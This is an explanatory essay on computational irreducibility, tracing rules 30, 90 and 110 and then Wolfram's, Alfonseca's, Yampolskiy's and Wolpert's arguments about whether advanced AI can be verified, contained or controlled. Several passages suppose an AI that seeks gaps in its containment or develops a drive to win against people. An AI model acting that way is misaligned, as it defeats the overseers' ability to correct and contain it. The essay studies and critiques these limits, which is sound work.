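# Computational irreducibility in the debate over AI risk: can AI be controlled, and could it dominate?

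## What computational irreducibility says

A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less computation than running it takes. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and the founder of Wolfram Research, proposed the idea in the 1980s. People now draw opposite conclusions from it about the risks of artificial intelligence. Some argue that if an advanced AI is irreducible, nobody can predict everything it will do, so nobody can guarantee that it will stay harmless. Others argue that if the world is irreducible, an AI could not predict events and plan well enough to take over.

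Four terms come from the AI side of this argument. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. *Verification* means showing, by proof or by checking every case, that a system will always or never behave in a stated way. A *superintelligence* is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. *Domination* means that an AI, or a group of AIs, gains lasting control over what happens to humanity despite human resistance.

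### Two rules and one black cell

Wolfram came to the idea through cellular automata. The first ones he studied are about as simple as programs get. Each has a row of cells, coloured black (1) or white (0), and a rule that sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule needs a result for each, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. Each rule is numbered by reading its eight results as a binary number. Rule 30's results are 00011110, according to the online encyclopaedia MathWorld.

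Under rule 90, a cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours was black. If black is 1 and white is 0, the new value is the sum of the two neighbours modulo 2, which is 1 if the sum is odd and 0 if it is even. Starting from a single black cell, the rule produces Pascal's triangle with odd entries black and even entries white. The entries are the binomial coefficients C(t, k), so the cell at step t and position x, counted from the starting cell, is C(t, (t+x)/2) modulo 2 when t + x is even, and white when t + x is odd.

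A nineteenth-century theorem shows whether a binomial coefficient is odd or even without computing it. C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of t. At step 5 of rule 90, t is 101 in binary. At position −3, k is 1, or 001, whose only 1 lines up with a 1 in 101, so the cell is black. At position −1, k is 2, or 010, which has a 1 where 101 has a 0, so the cell is white. One million has 20 binary digits, so one cell at step 1,000,000 can be found by comparing two strings of about 20 digits, without computing the 999,999 rows in between.

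Nobody has found a counterpart to the digit comparison for rule 30, although the rule looks no harder. A cell's new value is its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour (or both) is black. Starting from one black cell, the first rows are 1, 111, 11001, 1101111 and 110010001. The left of the pattern has some regularity, but much of the rest looks random, and Wolfram's company used rule 30 for many years as the source of random numbers in its software. The direct way to find a cell's value is to fill in the rows above it, which takes on the order of t² cell updates for a cell at step t, or 10^12 at step 1,000,000.

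A rule with an easy formula can differ by a single multiplication from a rule with no known easy formula. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram writes rule 30 as p + q + r + qr modulo 2, where p, q and r are the left, middle and right cells. Forty years of searching have produced no easy formula for this rule. Removing the product qr gives rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory and formulas that are quick to compute. For example, the nth cell in the column next to rule 150's centre depends only on whether n ends in an even or odd number of zeros in binary.

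### Wolfram's claim and a stricter version of it

Wolfram's 1985 paper *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics* extended the point from automata to physics. *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) restates his conjecture that, for most systems whose behaviour can be calculated by simulating each step, there is no shortcut to step n.

Wolfram's 2002 book, *A New Kind of Science*, supports the conjecture with a general hypothesis that builds on the idea of universal computation. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer, with a head that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed table of instructions. Some Turing machines can imitate every other one, given a suitable starting tape. *Universal computation* is a system's ability, when suitably set up, to carry out any computation that any computer can. Wolfram's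 hypothesis, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, is that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are equally sophisticated as computations, whether they take place in a brain, a chip, a turbulent fluid or a row of cells.

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, derives irreducibility from the Principle of Computational Equivalence. Predicting a system requires computation, and by the principle, the predictor's computations are at most as sophisticated as the system's own. The predictor therefore can't systematically jump ahead, because that would require more sophisticated computations than the system's. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram adds that the same holds when the predictor is an AI.

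This argument has a gap, because two systems may be capable of exactly the same computations and still need very different numbers of steps for a given one. For example, a universal automaton set up to add two numbers might take thousands of steps, while a person who understood the set-up could add the numbers directly. Wolfram grants in his essay on the rule 30 prizes that we can infer from a system's universality only that suitable starting conditions exist, not "how long it will take to compute a particular result". The principle is a reason to expect irreducibility to be common, but it does not prove that any particular process is irreducible.

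A proof would also need a precise definition, and Zwirn and Delahaye found the usual wording too imprecise. Taken literally, "no way to reach step n except through all the earlier steps" is too strict, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of every state and correct only the last. That program would reach step n without passing through the true earlier states, but it would not be a shortcut.

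Zwirn and Delahaye's definition allows for such detours. Let f(n) be the state after n steps. An enumerator is a program that computes f(1), f(2) and so on up to f(n) in order, and T(n) is the time the fastest enumerator takes. A program *approximates* an enumerator if it produces intermediate results in order, one for each f(i), and a fixed second program can extract each f(i) from its intermediate result in far less time than T(n)/n, the average time per step. The process is irreducible if every program that computes f(n) for all n approximates an enumerator. Zwirn and Delahaye then prove, as the informal idea suggests, that for an irreducible process no program that works for all n is faster than the fastest enumerator by more than a constant factor. The proof turns any such program into an enumerator by adding the n extractions, which together take negligible time compared with T(n),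 so the original program could not have been substantially faster than the fastest enumerator.

The definition concerns general methods, because any single finite question can be answered by a trivially fast program that just prints the answer. It also counts steps rather than time, so a fast computer with an accurate model and the starting state can simulate a slow process and finish first, however irreducible the process is. Irreducibility rules out getting the answer with substantially less work.

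### What is proved and what is conjecture

Some computations provably have no substantial shortcut. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, a standard result in computer science that machines with more time can solve strictly more problems. For example, Zwirn and Delahaye note that a machine can solve some problems in on the order of n² log² n steps that no machine of the same kind can solve in on the order of n². The proof constructs a problem specifically so that every faster program gets at least one case wrong. Zwirn and Delahaye deduce that nobody can speed up a universal Turing machine by more than a small logarithmic factor across everything it runs. The theorem does not establish whether a rule that someone found by drawing black and white cells has a shortcut.

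Theorists have come closest to such a verdict with rule 110. Under this rule, a 0 becomes a 1 if its right neighbour is 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1 (Cook, 2009, *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*). Matthew Cook proved that the rule is universal. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) breaks his proof into two parts, both of which use a cyclic tag system. At each step, such a system removes the first symbol from a string of 0s and 1s and, if that symbol was a 1, adds the next block from a rotating list to the end of the string. Cook showed that some cyclic tag system can imitate a universal Turing machine, and that rule 110 can imitate that tag system through collisions between patterns that travel along the row.

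Cook's construction seemed to need exponentially many steps to imitate a Turing machine. *P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) reduced this to a polynomial number, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the machine's running time. Predicting t steps of rule 110 is therefore *P-complete*, which means that any problem a computer can solve in polynomial time can be translated into a question about rule 110. If many processors working in parallel could answer these questions in time that grew only as a power of log t, they could solve all those problems similarly fast. Most computer scientists believe this is impossible, though nobody has proved it.

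That is strong evidence that no formula covering every starting row of rule 110 takes as little computation as rule 90's, but it is much weaker than irreducibility. The evidence concerns speed-ups from parallel processors and depends on an unproved belief. P-completeness would still hold if someone cut the work of an ordinary simulation from t² to t^1.5. It also concerns the hardest starting rows, so a particular row, such as one black cell, may be easy to predict.

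The published theorems do not prove that rule 110 is irreducible, but several authors have claimed that it is. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), a machine-learning paper, infers from the rule's universality that finding a cell's value "requires simulating each step in sequence, without shortcuts". The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld also treated universality as proof of irreducibility. In 2011 Zwirn and Delahaye listed rule 110 only as a candidate for irreducibility, along with rule 30, n! and the nth prime number. *Explaining Emergence* (2023), which uses a refined version of their definition, still says that the irreducibility of rule 110 "remains to be rigorously demonstrated".

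Nobody has proved that rule 30 is universal, and Wolfram sees no obvious route to a proof, because its pattern lacks the separable moving parts that Cook used in his proof. In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about the column below the starting cell: whether it ever begins to repeat, whether black and white are equally frequent in the long run, and whether computing its nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. He "strongly" suspects that the rule is irreducible, but the evidence is mostly that attempts to find a shortcut have failed. The first billion cells of the column show no period and contain 500,025,038 black cells, close to half. Wolfram also tried statistical tests and a neural network, but found nothing he could use to predict the column.

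He acknowledges that runs of data like this can mislead. He found a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for about 250 steps and then settles on one colour for at least a million. Proofs that no fast program exists are among the hardest in mathematics, and almost all the explicit lower bounds established so far are weak.

Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of the rule 30 pattern can both become periodic. *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proves that the centre column cannot stay one colour for good, whatever finite pattern one starts from, but leaves every other period open. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) bears more directly on shortcuts. A machine with a handful of internal states can produce the rule 150 column described above by reading the binary digits of n from last to first.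 The paper shows that any such machine would need at least 8,191 states for rule 30's centre column. This excludes only small machines of one type, and the paper leaves all three prize questions unanswered. Both papers date from September 2026. The position could change quickly, because mathematicians using AI have settled hundreds of old open problems since then, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026).

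### Pockets of reducibility

Even a process with no overall shortcut has features that one can predict with little computation. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility, and holds that every irreducible system contains infinitely many. Some are trivial. Rule 30 is the standard example of an unpredictable automaton, but when it starts from one black cell, the leftmost cell of every row is black. Other pockets cover much of the pattern. *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30* (2023) discusses the diagonals on the left side, each of which eventually repeats. Wolfram measured the border between this orderly region and the disorder to its right over the first 100,000 steps, and found that it drifted left by about 0.252 cells a step, while the left edge of the pattern moved one cell a step. More than a third of each row is therefore orderly.

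The best-known systematic search for such pockets is Israeli and Goldenfeld's 2004 paper, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*. They noted that physicists seldom want every detail of a system, just as weather forecasters don't track individual molecules, and asked whether a less detailed version of an automaton might follow a simple rule of its own.

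Their method groups N neighbouring cells into a block and looks at the automaton only every N steps. A block has 2^N possible states, which they sort into a smaller number of kinds, discarding the rest of the information. Whenever two groups of three neighbouring blocks look alike after sorting, the blocks they produce N steps later must also look alike. If this holds, the kinds form a new automaton with its own rule, which predicts the kind of every block exactly, for any starting row and for all time. If it fails, they try another N or another sorting.

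Israeli and Goldenfeld applied this to rule 146, whose pattern looks random. They grouped the cells into blocks of three and counted a block as black only if all three cells were black. The resulting automaton follows rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both neighbours are black, so every black patch shrinks at a steady rate and vanishes. The small-scale detail of rule 146 remains as hard to predict as before, but the decay of its larger black patches is easy to predict.

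Israeli and Goldenfeld found at least one consistent blurring for 240 of the 256 rules. Blurring does not always simplify an automaton, however; rule 105, for instance, turns into rule 150, which is of comparable complexity. The 16 rules for which they found no blurring include rule 30 and its mirror-image and colour-swapped versions. They did not know whether they failed on these rules because of limited computing power or something deeper.

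Rule 110 could be simplified in two ways. With blocks of five cells, it maps onto rule 0, under which everything turns white after one step. This works because the block 01010 can occur in a starting row, but rule 110 never produces it. If one counts that block as black and the other 31 as white, the blurred picture is blank from the first step on. This prediction about a universal system always holds, but it is of almost no interest, as the authors half concede with the phrase "however trivial". They also found blurrings with many colours, which keep more of the behaviour and simplify it less. With blocks of eleven cells, these eliminated 463 of the 2,048 possible block states. Later writers have overstated the result. *Prediction* (2010), for example, reports that from the right coarse-grained perspective rule 110 becomes "relatively simple and predictable".

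Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of a physical system's complexity, because a system may be irreducible in detail and still obey a simple theory at the scale people care about. Their examples show that this can happen, but they don't guarantee that a system's predictable features will include the ones somebody needs. For rule 110, the simple theory did not include them. Each system has to be checked separately for useful pockets of reducibility.

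### Irreducibility, undecidability and chaos

People arguing about AI often confuse three obstacles to prediction that have similar names. Irreducibility limits how quickly someone can predict a process, even if they know its rule and starting state perfectly, but they can always get the answer by running the process. Computing an automaton's state after t steps doesn't even take much computation by the standards of computer science. *Life Without Death is P-complete* (2018) gives an upper bound on the order of t² steps for a one-dimensional automaton. Problems that theorists call *intractable* are much harder. They can be solved in principle but are believed to need impractically many steps in the worst case. Running an automaton backwards can be intractable, because finding a starting row of n cells that leads to a given later row may require searching through as many as 2^n candidates.

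*Undecidable* describes a yes-or-no question for which no single procedure gives the right answer in every case. The original example is Alan Turing's halting problem, the question whether a given program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose some procedure H always answered it correctly. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program, runs H to learn whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite: D loops for ever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops". Now give D its own text. Whatever H answers about D is wrong, so there is no such H. (Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what programs compute.)

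Rule 110 has the same difficulty because it is universal. *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) cites the problem of determining, from the middle part of a starting row, whether a certain structure, labelled F, will ever appear. No procedure can answer this for all starting rows. The difficulty arises because the question sets no limit on the number of steps. Anyone can find out whether F appears within a million steps by running the automaton. Undecidability also applies to the whole collection of cases, and many individual cases are easy, such as whether a program whose only instruction is "stop" will halt.

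Chaos is the exponential growth of small errors in a system's measured starting state. It limits prediction because we don't know the present state exactly. A standard example is the logistic map, which repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). If the starting number is sin²θ, the value after n steps is sin²(2^n θ), so an error in the angle θ doubles at every step. An error of one millionth swamps the answer after about 20 steps. This is the *prediction horizon*, the time after which a forecast is no better than a guess from averages. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends it by only ten steps. The same arithmetic appears in the AI debate in a calculation about a pinball machine.

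The logistic map also shows that a system can be chaotic without being irreducible. Given the exact starting angle, the formula gives step n directly. The only obstacle to prediction is measuring that angle exactly, which no amount of computing power can solve. Rule 30, by contrast, starts from a single black cell that is known exactly, so the only obstacle is the computation itself.

*Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (Azadi, 2025) runs into a problem by merging the ideas. The preprint aims to prove that any truly autonomous system raises undecidable questions about its future behaviour and is therefore irreducible. It formally defines a process as irreducible if, for almost all inputs, the shortest program that turns the input into the output is about as long, in symbols, as the process is in steps. But the process is itself such a program, so the shortest one can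 never be much longer than it. A ten-line program that runs for a trillion steps is still ten lines long. No process whose running time keeps growing with its input can satisfy the definition, which therefore excludes rule 30 as well as rule 90.

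## Wolfram's case that nobody can guarantee what an AI will do

Wolfram has argued since at least 2016 that nobody can write rules for a powerful AI and know everything that will follow from them. He makes the argument most fully in a March 2023 essay, written a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He expects people to let AIs run much of the world, and thinks they will have to do so without a guarantee of what the AIs will do. He doesn't call for a halt to AI.

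### The argument step by step

Wolfram first argues that if an AI makes full use of computation, there is no systematic shortcut for predicting what it will do. He adds that an irreducible environment also makes an AI's behavior hard to predict, because what the AI does depends on what happens around it.

He then considers how a developer might try to guarantee the AI's behaviour. Explicit rules work for simple tasks, but the more computation lies between a rule and its outcome, the harder it is to know which rule to write. Training the AI on examples of good behaviour leaves it to extrapolate to new cases, and nobody can know whether a given set of examples will produce a system that can make a particular mistake. Tests show only what the AI did in the tests. Wolfram thinks that if an AI passed them all and then faced an earthquake unlike any before it, we would learn its response only when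 the earthquake came.

A proof would cover every case, which tests cannot do. But Wolfram argues that irreducibility prevents anyone from proving that an AI will never do anything "crazy", for any realistic definition of the word. He grants that nobody can prove this about human leaders either, but thinks people find them more comforting because they will suffer from their own mistakes along with everyone else.

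Wolfram concludes that the only systematic way to rule out surprises is to make the AI reducible, which means giving up the full power of computation. In Mangu-Ward's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI* (2024), an interview for *Reason* magazine, he said that if we constrain an AI until it does only what we want and can predict, "it can't do very much".

### From one run to every case

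Irreducibility concerns how much computation it takes to work out a single run of a program, but a guarantee has to cover every situation the AI might encounter. In his 2019 *Testimony before the Senate Subcommittee on Communications, Technology, Innovation, and the Internet*, Wolfram adds that finding out whether a program can ever do a certain thing may mean checking infinitely many inputs. His case depends on both the work needed to check each situation and the unlimited number of situations.

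Even so, some guarantees about such systems are easy to prove. For example, the leftmost cell in each row of rule 30's pattern is always black. The cell just beyond the left edge is white, with a white cell to its left and a black one to its right, and rule 30 always turns such a cell black in the next row. This short proof covers infinitely many rows. Wolfram himself uses the leftmost cell as an example of something one can be sure about.

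Wolfram's argument depends on whether "never does anything crazy" is predictable, like the leftmost cell in rule 30, or unpredictable, like its centre column. He says that any realistic definition of "crazy" runs into irreducibility, but he doesn't show why, and irreducibility alone can't settle the question. I find him persuasive about broad definitions, such as "never causes serious harm", because harm depends on how an action plays out in a complicated world.

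 Narrow definitions, such as "never deletes a file", leave much less to the world and may be easier to secure.

Wolfram also concedes in his testimony that developers who want their results to have a particular property can almost always get it by changing the training data or the network. For instance, a program that learns to tell cats from dogs may mistake a spotted cat for a dog if all the spotted animals in its training pictures were dogs. The developers can insist on equal numbers of spotted and unspotted cats. This makes the error less likely, but doesn't prove that the program will never make it.

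The argument also covers only AIs that do irreducible computation, and Wolfram suspects that systems like ChatGPT mostly do something much shallower.

### Why an AI constitution would have unforeseen consequences

Wolfram still thinks AIs will need a written code of conduct. In *Computational Law, Symbolic Discourse and the AI Constitution* (2016), he imagines telling an AI to get cookies from the store. The instruction doesn't mention stealing, so the AI needs background rules that forbid it. He wants people to write such rules in a language that is as precise as a programming language but can describe everyday life. He has spent decades developing his company's Wolfram Language with that goal. If AIs come to run things like money supplies and border controls, their role will resemble a government's, and their rules will amount to a constitution.

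Wolfram doubts that a short list of principles for AIs would be enough, and compares the problem to arithmetic. In the late 1800s Giuseppe Peano wrote down axioms that were meant to define the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem of 1931 implied that no finite set of axioms could describe the ordinary whole numbers and nothing else. Peano's axioms also fit bizarre number systems in which no finite procedure can carry out addition. Wolfram expects any list of rules for AIs to allow unintended behaviour in a similar way, with each surprise calling for another rule, without end. In his Senate testimony he calls this "ethical incompleteness".

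Wolfram's analogy with Gödel's theorem doesn't prove anything about ethics. The theorem applies to formal systems that can express arithmetic, and Wolfram doesn't show that a code of conduct for AIs must fail in the same way. He himself calls ethical incompleteness "presumably a fundamental result". He also argues, more simply and without Gödel, that a constitution's results depend on how AIs apply it in a computationally irreducible world, so its drafters can't work out all the results beforehand and will dislike some of them.

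He also suggests that no finite procedure may be able to tell whether a civilisation would survive for ever under a given constitution. This is the halting problem with a civilisation in place of a program. A finite procedure could answer the question for just the next hundred years, but it might need as much computation as the hundred years themselves.

Human law has unforeseen consequences too. When an unexpected case comes up, a court sets a precedent or a legislature changes the law to patch it. In his 2023 essay, Wolfram imagines AIs automatically carrying out a huge network of contracts under their constitution. People might see a bad outcome as a bug, but the AIs would have no reason to, because they would have followed the constitution correctly, and nobody would be in a position to patch it.

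Writing an amendment procedure into the constitution would not solve the problem. Wolfram considers a rule that changes 1% of the code every year, but something has to choose which 1%, and at some point the drafters must fix the method of choosing once and for all. If the constitution instead revised itself in response to events, nobody could predict whether the revisions would be good, which was the original problem.

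These difficulties come from taking people out of the process. If people can still stop the AIs and change the rules, they can patch an AI constitution much as they patch human law, even though they can't foresee what will go wrong. Wolfram's argument is therefore a good reason not to rely on a constitution without human supervision, but it doesn't show that a supervised one would fail.

Wolfram has become less confident that AIs would follow the rules. In 2016 he thought AIs might lack our "brutish instincts", since they hadn't evolved through billions of years of competition for survival. By 2023 he was warning that AIs which learn from people might pick up a drive to win, perhaps against us. He hoped a constitution would help prevent this.

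### Living with AIs as we live with the weather

Wolfram compares a world run by AIs to the weather. Much of the weather is irreducible, so forecasters can predict only some of its features. He expects AI systems to produce surprises too, perhaps including a counterpart of a hurricane or an ice age. He thinks the best people can do is build a civilisation that such events don't fundamentally threaten.

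We choose the rules of AIs but not those of nature. Wolfram thinks this helps less than it seems to, because knowing the rules of an irreducible system doesn't tell us how it will behave. He also thinks AIs are worse than the weather in one way. Our bodies and minds have adapted to nature over billions of years, and we have learned to use its predictable features, but we have had no time to do the same with AIs.

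Unlike a storm hitting a sea wall, an AI with a goal might look for gaps in whatever people build to contain it, and the comparison leaves out this important difference.

### What Wolfram told the Senate

Wolfram applied his argument to existing technology in June 2019, when he testified about how internet platforms choose what to show their users. According to the hearing record, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Optimizing for Engagement* (2024), Senator John Thune called the hearing partly to examine whether Congress should consider requiring platforms to explain their algorithms. Thune was also preparing a bill to let users choose a service that didn't use their personal data to select content.

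Wolfram told the senators that opening up the systems to inspection wouldn't achieve much. A platform typically reduces each post and each user to hundreds or thousands of numerical features, and a program that has learned from past behaviour uses them to rank the posts. Few of these features match anything people have a word for. An inspector could trace every number through the program without finding a useful explanation, just as a record of every firing neuron wouldn't explain why a person made a decision. Even with the complete program, an inspector generally couldn't verify that it would never behave in a particular bad way.

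He also argued against restricting personal data. With no such data, he said, a platform could do little more than recommend whatever was most popular. He thought withholding only some of it would be pointless, because the platform could almost always infer the missing facts from the rest. This last point is statistical and doesn't depend on irreducibility.

Wolfram didn't want to tell the Senate only that things were impossible. In *Testifying at the Senate about A.I.-Selected Content on the Internet*, he recalls looking for a purely technical solution, giving up, and turning to the market. He came up with two proposals:

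- **Final ranking providers.** The platform would still extract the features, but outside companies would do the final ranking. Each user would choose a company to trust.
- **Constraint providers.** Outside companies would set conditions for the results, such as an equal average number of left-leaning and right-leaning items. The platform would train a version of its system to meet each set of conditions, and users would choose among them.

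Neither proposal provides a guarantee, because users couldn't verify their chosen provider's program any better than the platform's. But failures would spread less widely. Wolfram points out that if one AI selects content for everyone, a person who works out how to get bad content past it can reach everyone. With several providers, the content would probably get past only some of them. He similarly told Mangu-Ward that a society of AIs is more stable than a single AI in charge of everything. He also argues from irreducibility that no single AI could be best at everything.

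Variety works well when each failure does limited damage, as with a news feed, but it is less reassuring when one failure could be disastrous. If 20 independent systems each have a 1% chance of failing in a given year, they are extremely unlikely to all fail at once, but the chance that at least one fails is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

Eight days after the hearing, Thune (2019) praised Wolfram for offering ideas but still wanted users to be able to avoid algorithms that run on their personal data. Wolfram thought it was too early for an AI constitution, because the drafters of the US Constitution had thousands of years of political history to guide them and he saw nothing comparable for AI.

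### Two claims in the Walker interview

In *Stephen Wolfram — Constructing the Computational Paradigm*, the podcaster Joe Walker asked Wolfram whether irreducibility implies that a mathematical definition of alignment is impossible. Wolfram said yes, but his explanation conflates the claim that there is no mathematical definition of what we want from AIs with the claim that nobody can foresee all the consequences of a set of rules.

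Wolfram says that no definition exists because we don't want AIs to behave as people actually do, and people and cultures disagree about how they should behave. He adds that ethical questions can't be studied in isolation. For example, a choice between killing three giraffes and killing eighteen llamas could involve the religious beliefs of people who live near the giraffes and the supply chain for llama wool.

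None of this depends on irreducibility. If every AI were as easy to predict as rule 90, people would still disagree about what it should do. Conversely, we can define a property exactly and still be unable to tell whether a system has it, as the unanswered prize questions about rule 30 show. Irreducibility supports only the claim about unforeseen consequences, so the answer to Walker's question should have been no. In his 2023 essay, Wolfram separates deciding what counts as bad from making sure that an AI avoids it.

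Wolfram told Walker that he had met the practical problem on his own computer. He was about to let ChatGPT run whatever code it wrote for him when he realised that the code might log into his accounts or send emails. Forbidding it to change any files would also have stopped it from doing many useful things. For AIs in general, he suggests drawing up a couple of hundred possible principles, such as "an AI must always have an owner", and letting people choose among them. He expects them to regret some of their choices, and imagines people protesting against particular principles a few years later.

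*Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes this part of the interview and drew several objections. One commenter found Wolfram's thoughts on choosing principles sensible, but pointed out that someone also has to make the AI stick to them. Wolfram's remarks to Walker do leave this gap, since they are mostly about what happens when an AI follows its rules, and an AI may never learn to follow them.

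Another commenter complained that Wolfram rejects lists of principles and then proposes one. The complaint is only partly fair, because Wolfram rejects the idea that a list could be complete and offers his own as a starting point.

A third commenter thought Wolfram was making ethics look harder than it is, because rights and property already settle most questions about what people mustn't do to each other, without a full theory of what is good. The commenter also mentioned security systems that give a program only specific permissions. Such a system would help with Wolfram's ChatGPT problem, because he could let the code change files in one folder without giving it access to his email.

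The objection most relevant to guarantees came from a commenter replying to Wolfram's remarks on ethics. Social scientists and engineers also face countless interacting variables, the commenter noted, but they still estimate how well different options will turn out on average. The point applies equally to predicting AIs. Suppose an AI passes 10,000 tests without a serious failure. If its true failure rate were p, the chance of this record would be (1 − p)^10,000, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 0.03%. The developers can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.03%, without predicting any individual action.

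The estimate has two limits. A rate of 0.03% would still allow 300 failures a day in a system used a million times a day. That might be acceptable for an AI that recommends films, but not for one whose first serious failure could be irreversible. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble the situations the AI will meet later, and Wolfram's unprecedented earthquake is a case where they don't. Irreducibility doesn't rule out well-founded confidence in an AI, but that confidence is weakest for rare and unfamiliar events, where a guarantee would be most valuable.

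### Wolfram's position in 2026

Wolfram appears to stand by the 2023 argument. His publishing company, Wolfram Media, lists an ebook edition of the essay for summer 2026, with the same title and eleven section headings, including "Governance in an AI World" and "So Will It End Badly?". Wolfram's company website still marked the book "Coming Soon" in September. The publisher's description is mainly about work and human purpose.

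Wolfram was still relying on irreducibility in a question-and-answer session in May 2026, though there he applied it to science. He said that even when scientists know the laws governing a system, simulating it step by step can be hopelessly inefficient compared with running the experiment on real molecules. He thought the bottleneck in science was human understanding rather than the production of results, and that AI could add to the backlog of results people have yet to understand. People at his institute had just produced a large amount of material written mostly by AI. Some of it looked interesting and some was useless, and reading through it took a lot of effort.

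## Proofs that AI behaviour cannot be decided in general, and how far they reach

Wolfram's case against guarantees rests on a conjecture about complex processes. Several computer scientists have tried to strengthen that case with a theorem that follows from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. The theorem is beyond dispute and decades older than the debate over AI risk, but people disagree about what it means for someone building an AI.

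### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial property of what programs compute. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. The theorem covers what a program does, such as whether it ever prints the letter X. It doesn't cover how the code is written, such as whether it is longer than a thousand lines, which anyone can check by counting.

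To see why, suppose that a procedure P did answer it. We could then find out whether any program T stops on any input I. We would write a new program that runs T on I, hides whatever T prints, and then prints X. The new program prints X if T stops and nothing otherwise, so P's answer about it would show whether T stops. Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program and input, so P can't exist.

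The same trick works for every other non-trivial property. Consider a program that loops for ever and produces nothing, and suppose it lacks the property. Let G be some program that has it. The new program now runs T on I and then does whatever G does. If T stops, the new program behaves exactly like G and has the property. If T never stops, the new program is just another endless loop and lacks it. (If the endless loop has the property, choose a G that lacks it, and the argument runs the other way round.)

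"Never produces a harmful output" is a property of this kind, provided someone can define "harmful" precisely. A program that stops immediately has the property, and many programs lack it. So no procedure can sort all possible AIs into harmful and harmless ones.

### The harm-deciding function

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, applied this reasoning to a superintelligence that people keep isolated while they decide whether to let it act. R is its program and D is its input, the state of the world. These people would like a function Harm(R, D) that returns "true" if running R on D would harm humans and "false" otherwise. A second function, Control(R, D), would block the program if Harm returned "true" and let it run otherwise.

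The proof that nobody can write Harm uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes a program T and an input I. HaltHarm first runs T on I in isolation, so that this step can't hurt anyone. If T stops, HaltHarm then calls HarmHumans(), a routine that harms people in finite time. HaltHarm therefore harms people if and only if T stops on I, so a working Harm function would solve the halting problem.

This shows that Harm can't work for every program and input, but applying the result to a superintelligence requires a further assumption. Alfonseca and colleagues assume that, because a superintelligence and the world it deals with are arbitrarily complex, its program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine and its language must contain at least one operation that harms humans. They conclude that no algorithm can solve the containment problem in every case.

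In practice, they write, the guards must accept an "arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when they decide whether a machine is harmful. They don't think formal verification solves the problem either. It works for restricted programs such as train schedulers, but they think a machine that helps with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be restricted in that way. They add that by Rice's theorem we may not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived, since displaying superintelligence is also a property of what a program does.

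Alfonseca and colleagues are more cautious in the paper than in its title. They point out that people run billions of programs without any proof that these won't start a nuclear war, and are rightly confident that they won't. They doubt that the same practical safety carries over to a superintelligence, but they grant that computability theory can't settle the matter. The theorem rules out a single test that works perfectly for all programs. It doesn't rule out control, so it doesn't support the headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

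### Yampolskiy's wider case

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, gathers impossibility results from more than a dozen fields, including control theory, economics and ethics, and argues that they show that an advanced AI cannot be fully controlled. He wants people who believe such control is possible to prove it, and finds that nobody has.

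Yampolskiy's own proof concerns an AI that must carry out every order literally. Suppose it is ordered to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has failed to follow an order. Either way, the AI isn't under complete control. The argument is valid, but it shows only that nobody can carry out every order if some orders contradict themselves. An AI that replied "that order makes no sense" and waited for the next one would fail Yampolskiy's test without endangering anyone.

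He also offers a short proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict all its decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would be equally smart, which contradicts the definition of a superintelligence. The proof applies only to predicting every decision. Anyone can still predict, for example, that an AI with no network connection will not send an email.

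Yampolskiy gets more general support from the physicist David Wolpert, who studied what a device can find out about the universe it is part of, whether by computing, observing or remembering. Someone chooses the device's set-up to pose a yes-or-no question, and the device's conclusion is its answer. The device can infer a quantity if, for every yes-or-no question about that quantity, some set-up guarantees the right answer. No device can infer everything. For instance, none can correctly answer "Will your answer to this question be no?"

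Two devices also cannot infer each other if their set-ups can be chosen independently. If they could, some set-up of device A would guarantee that A's answer matches B's, and some set-up of device B would guarantee that B's answer is the opposite of A's. Choosing both set-ups at once would then make the two answers both the same and different, which is impossible. Under Wolpert's definition of control, a device can infer whatever it controls, so no device can control itself and no two independent devices can control each other.

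Wolpert's limits apply to any physical device, however powerful, including a superintelligence. But they rule out only mutual control and infallible control, so people could still control an AI that doesn't control them, or control one imperfectly.

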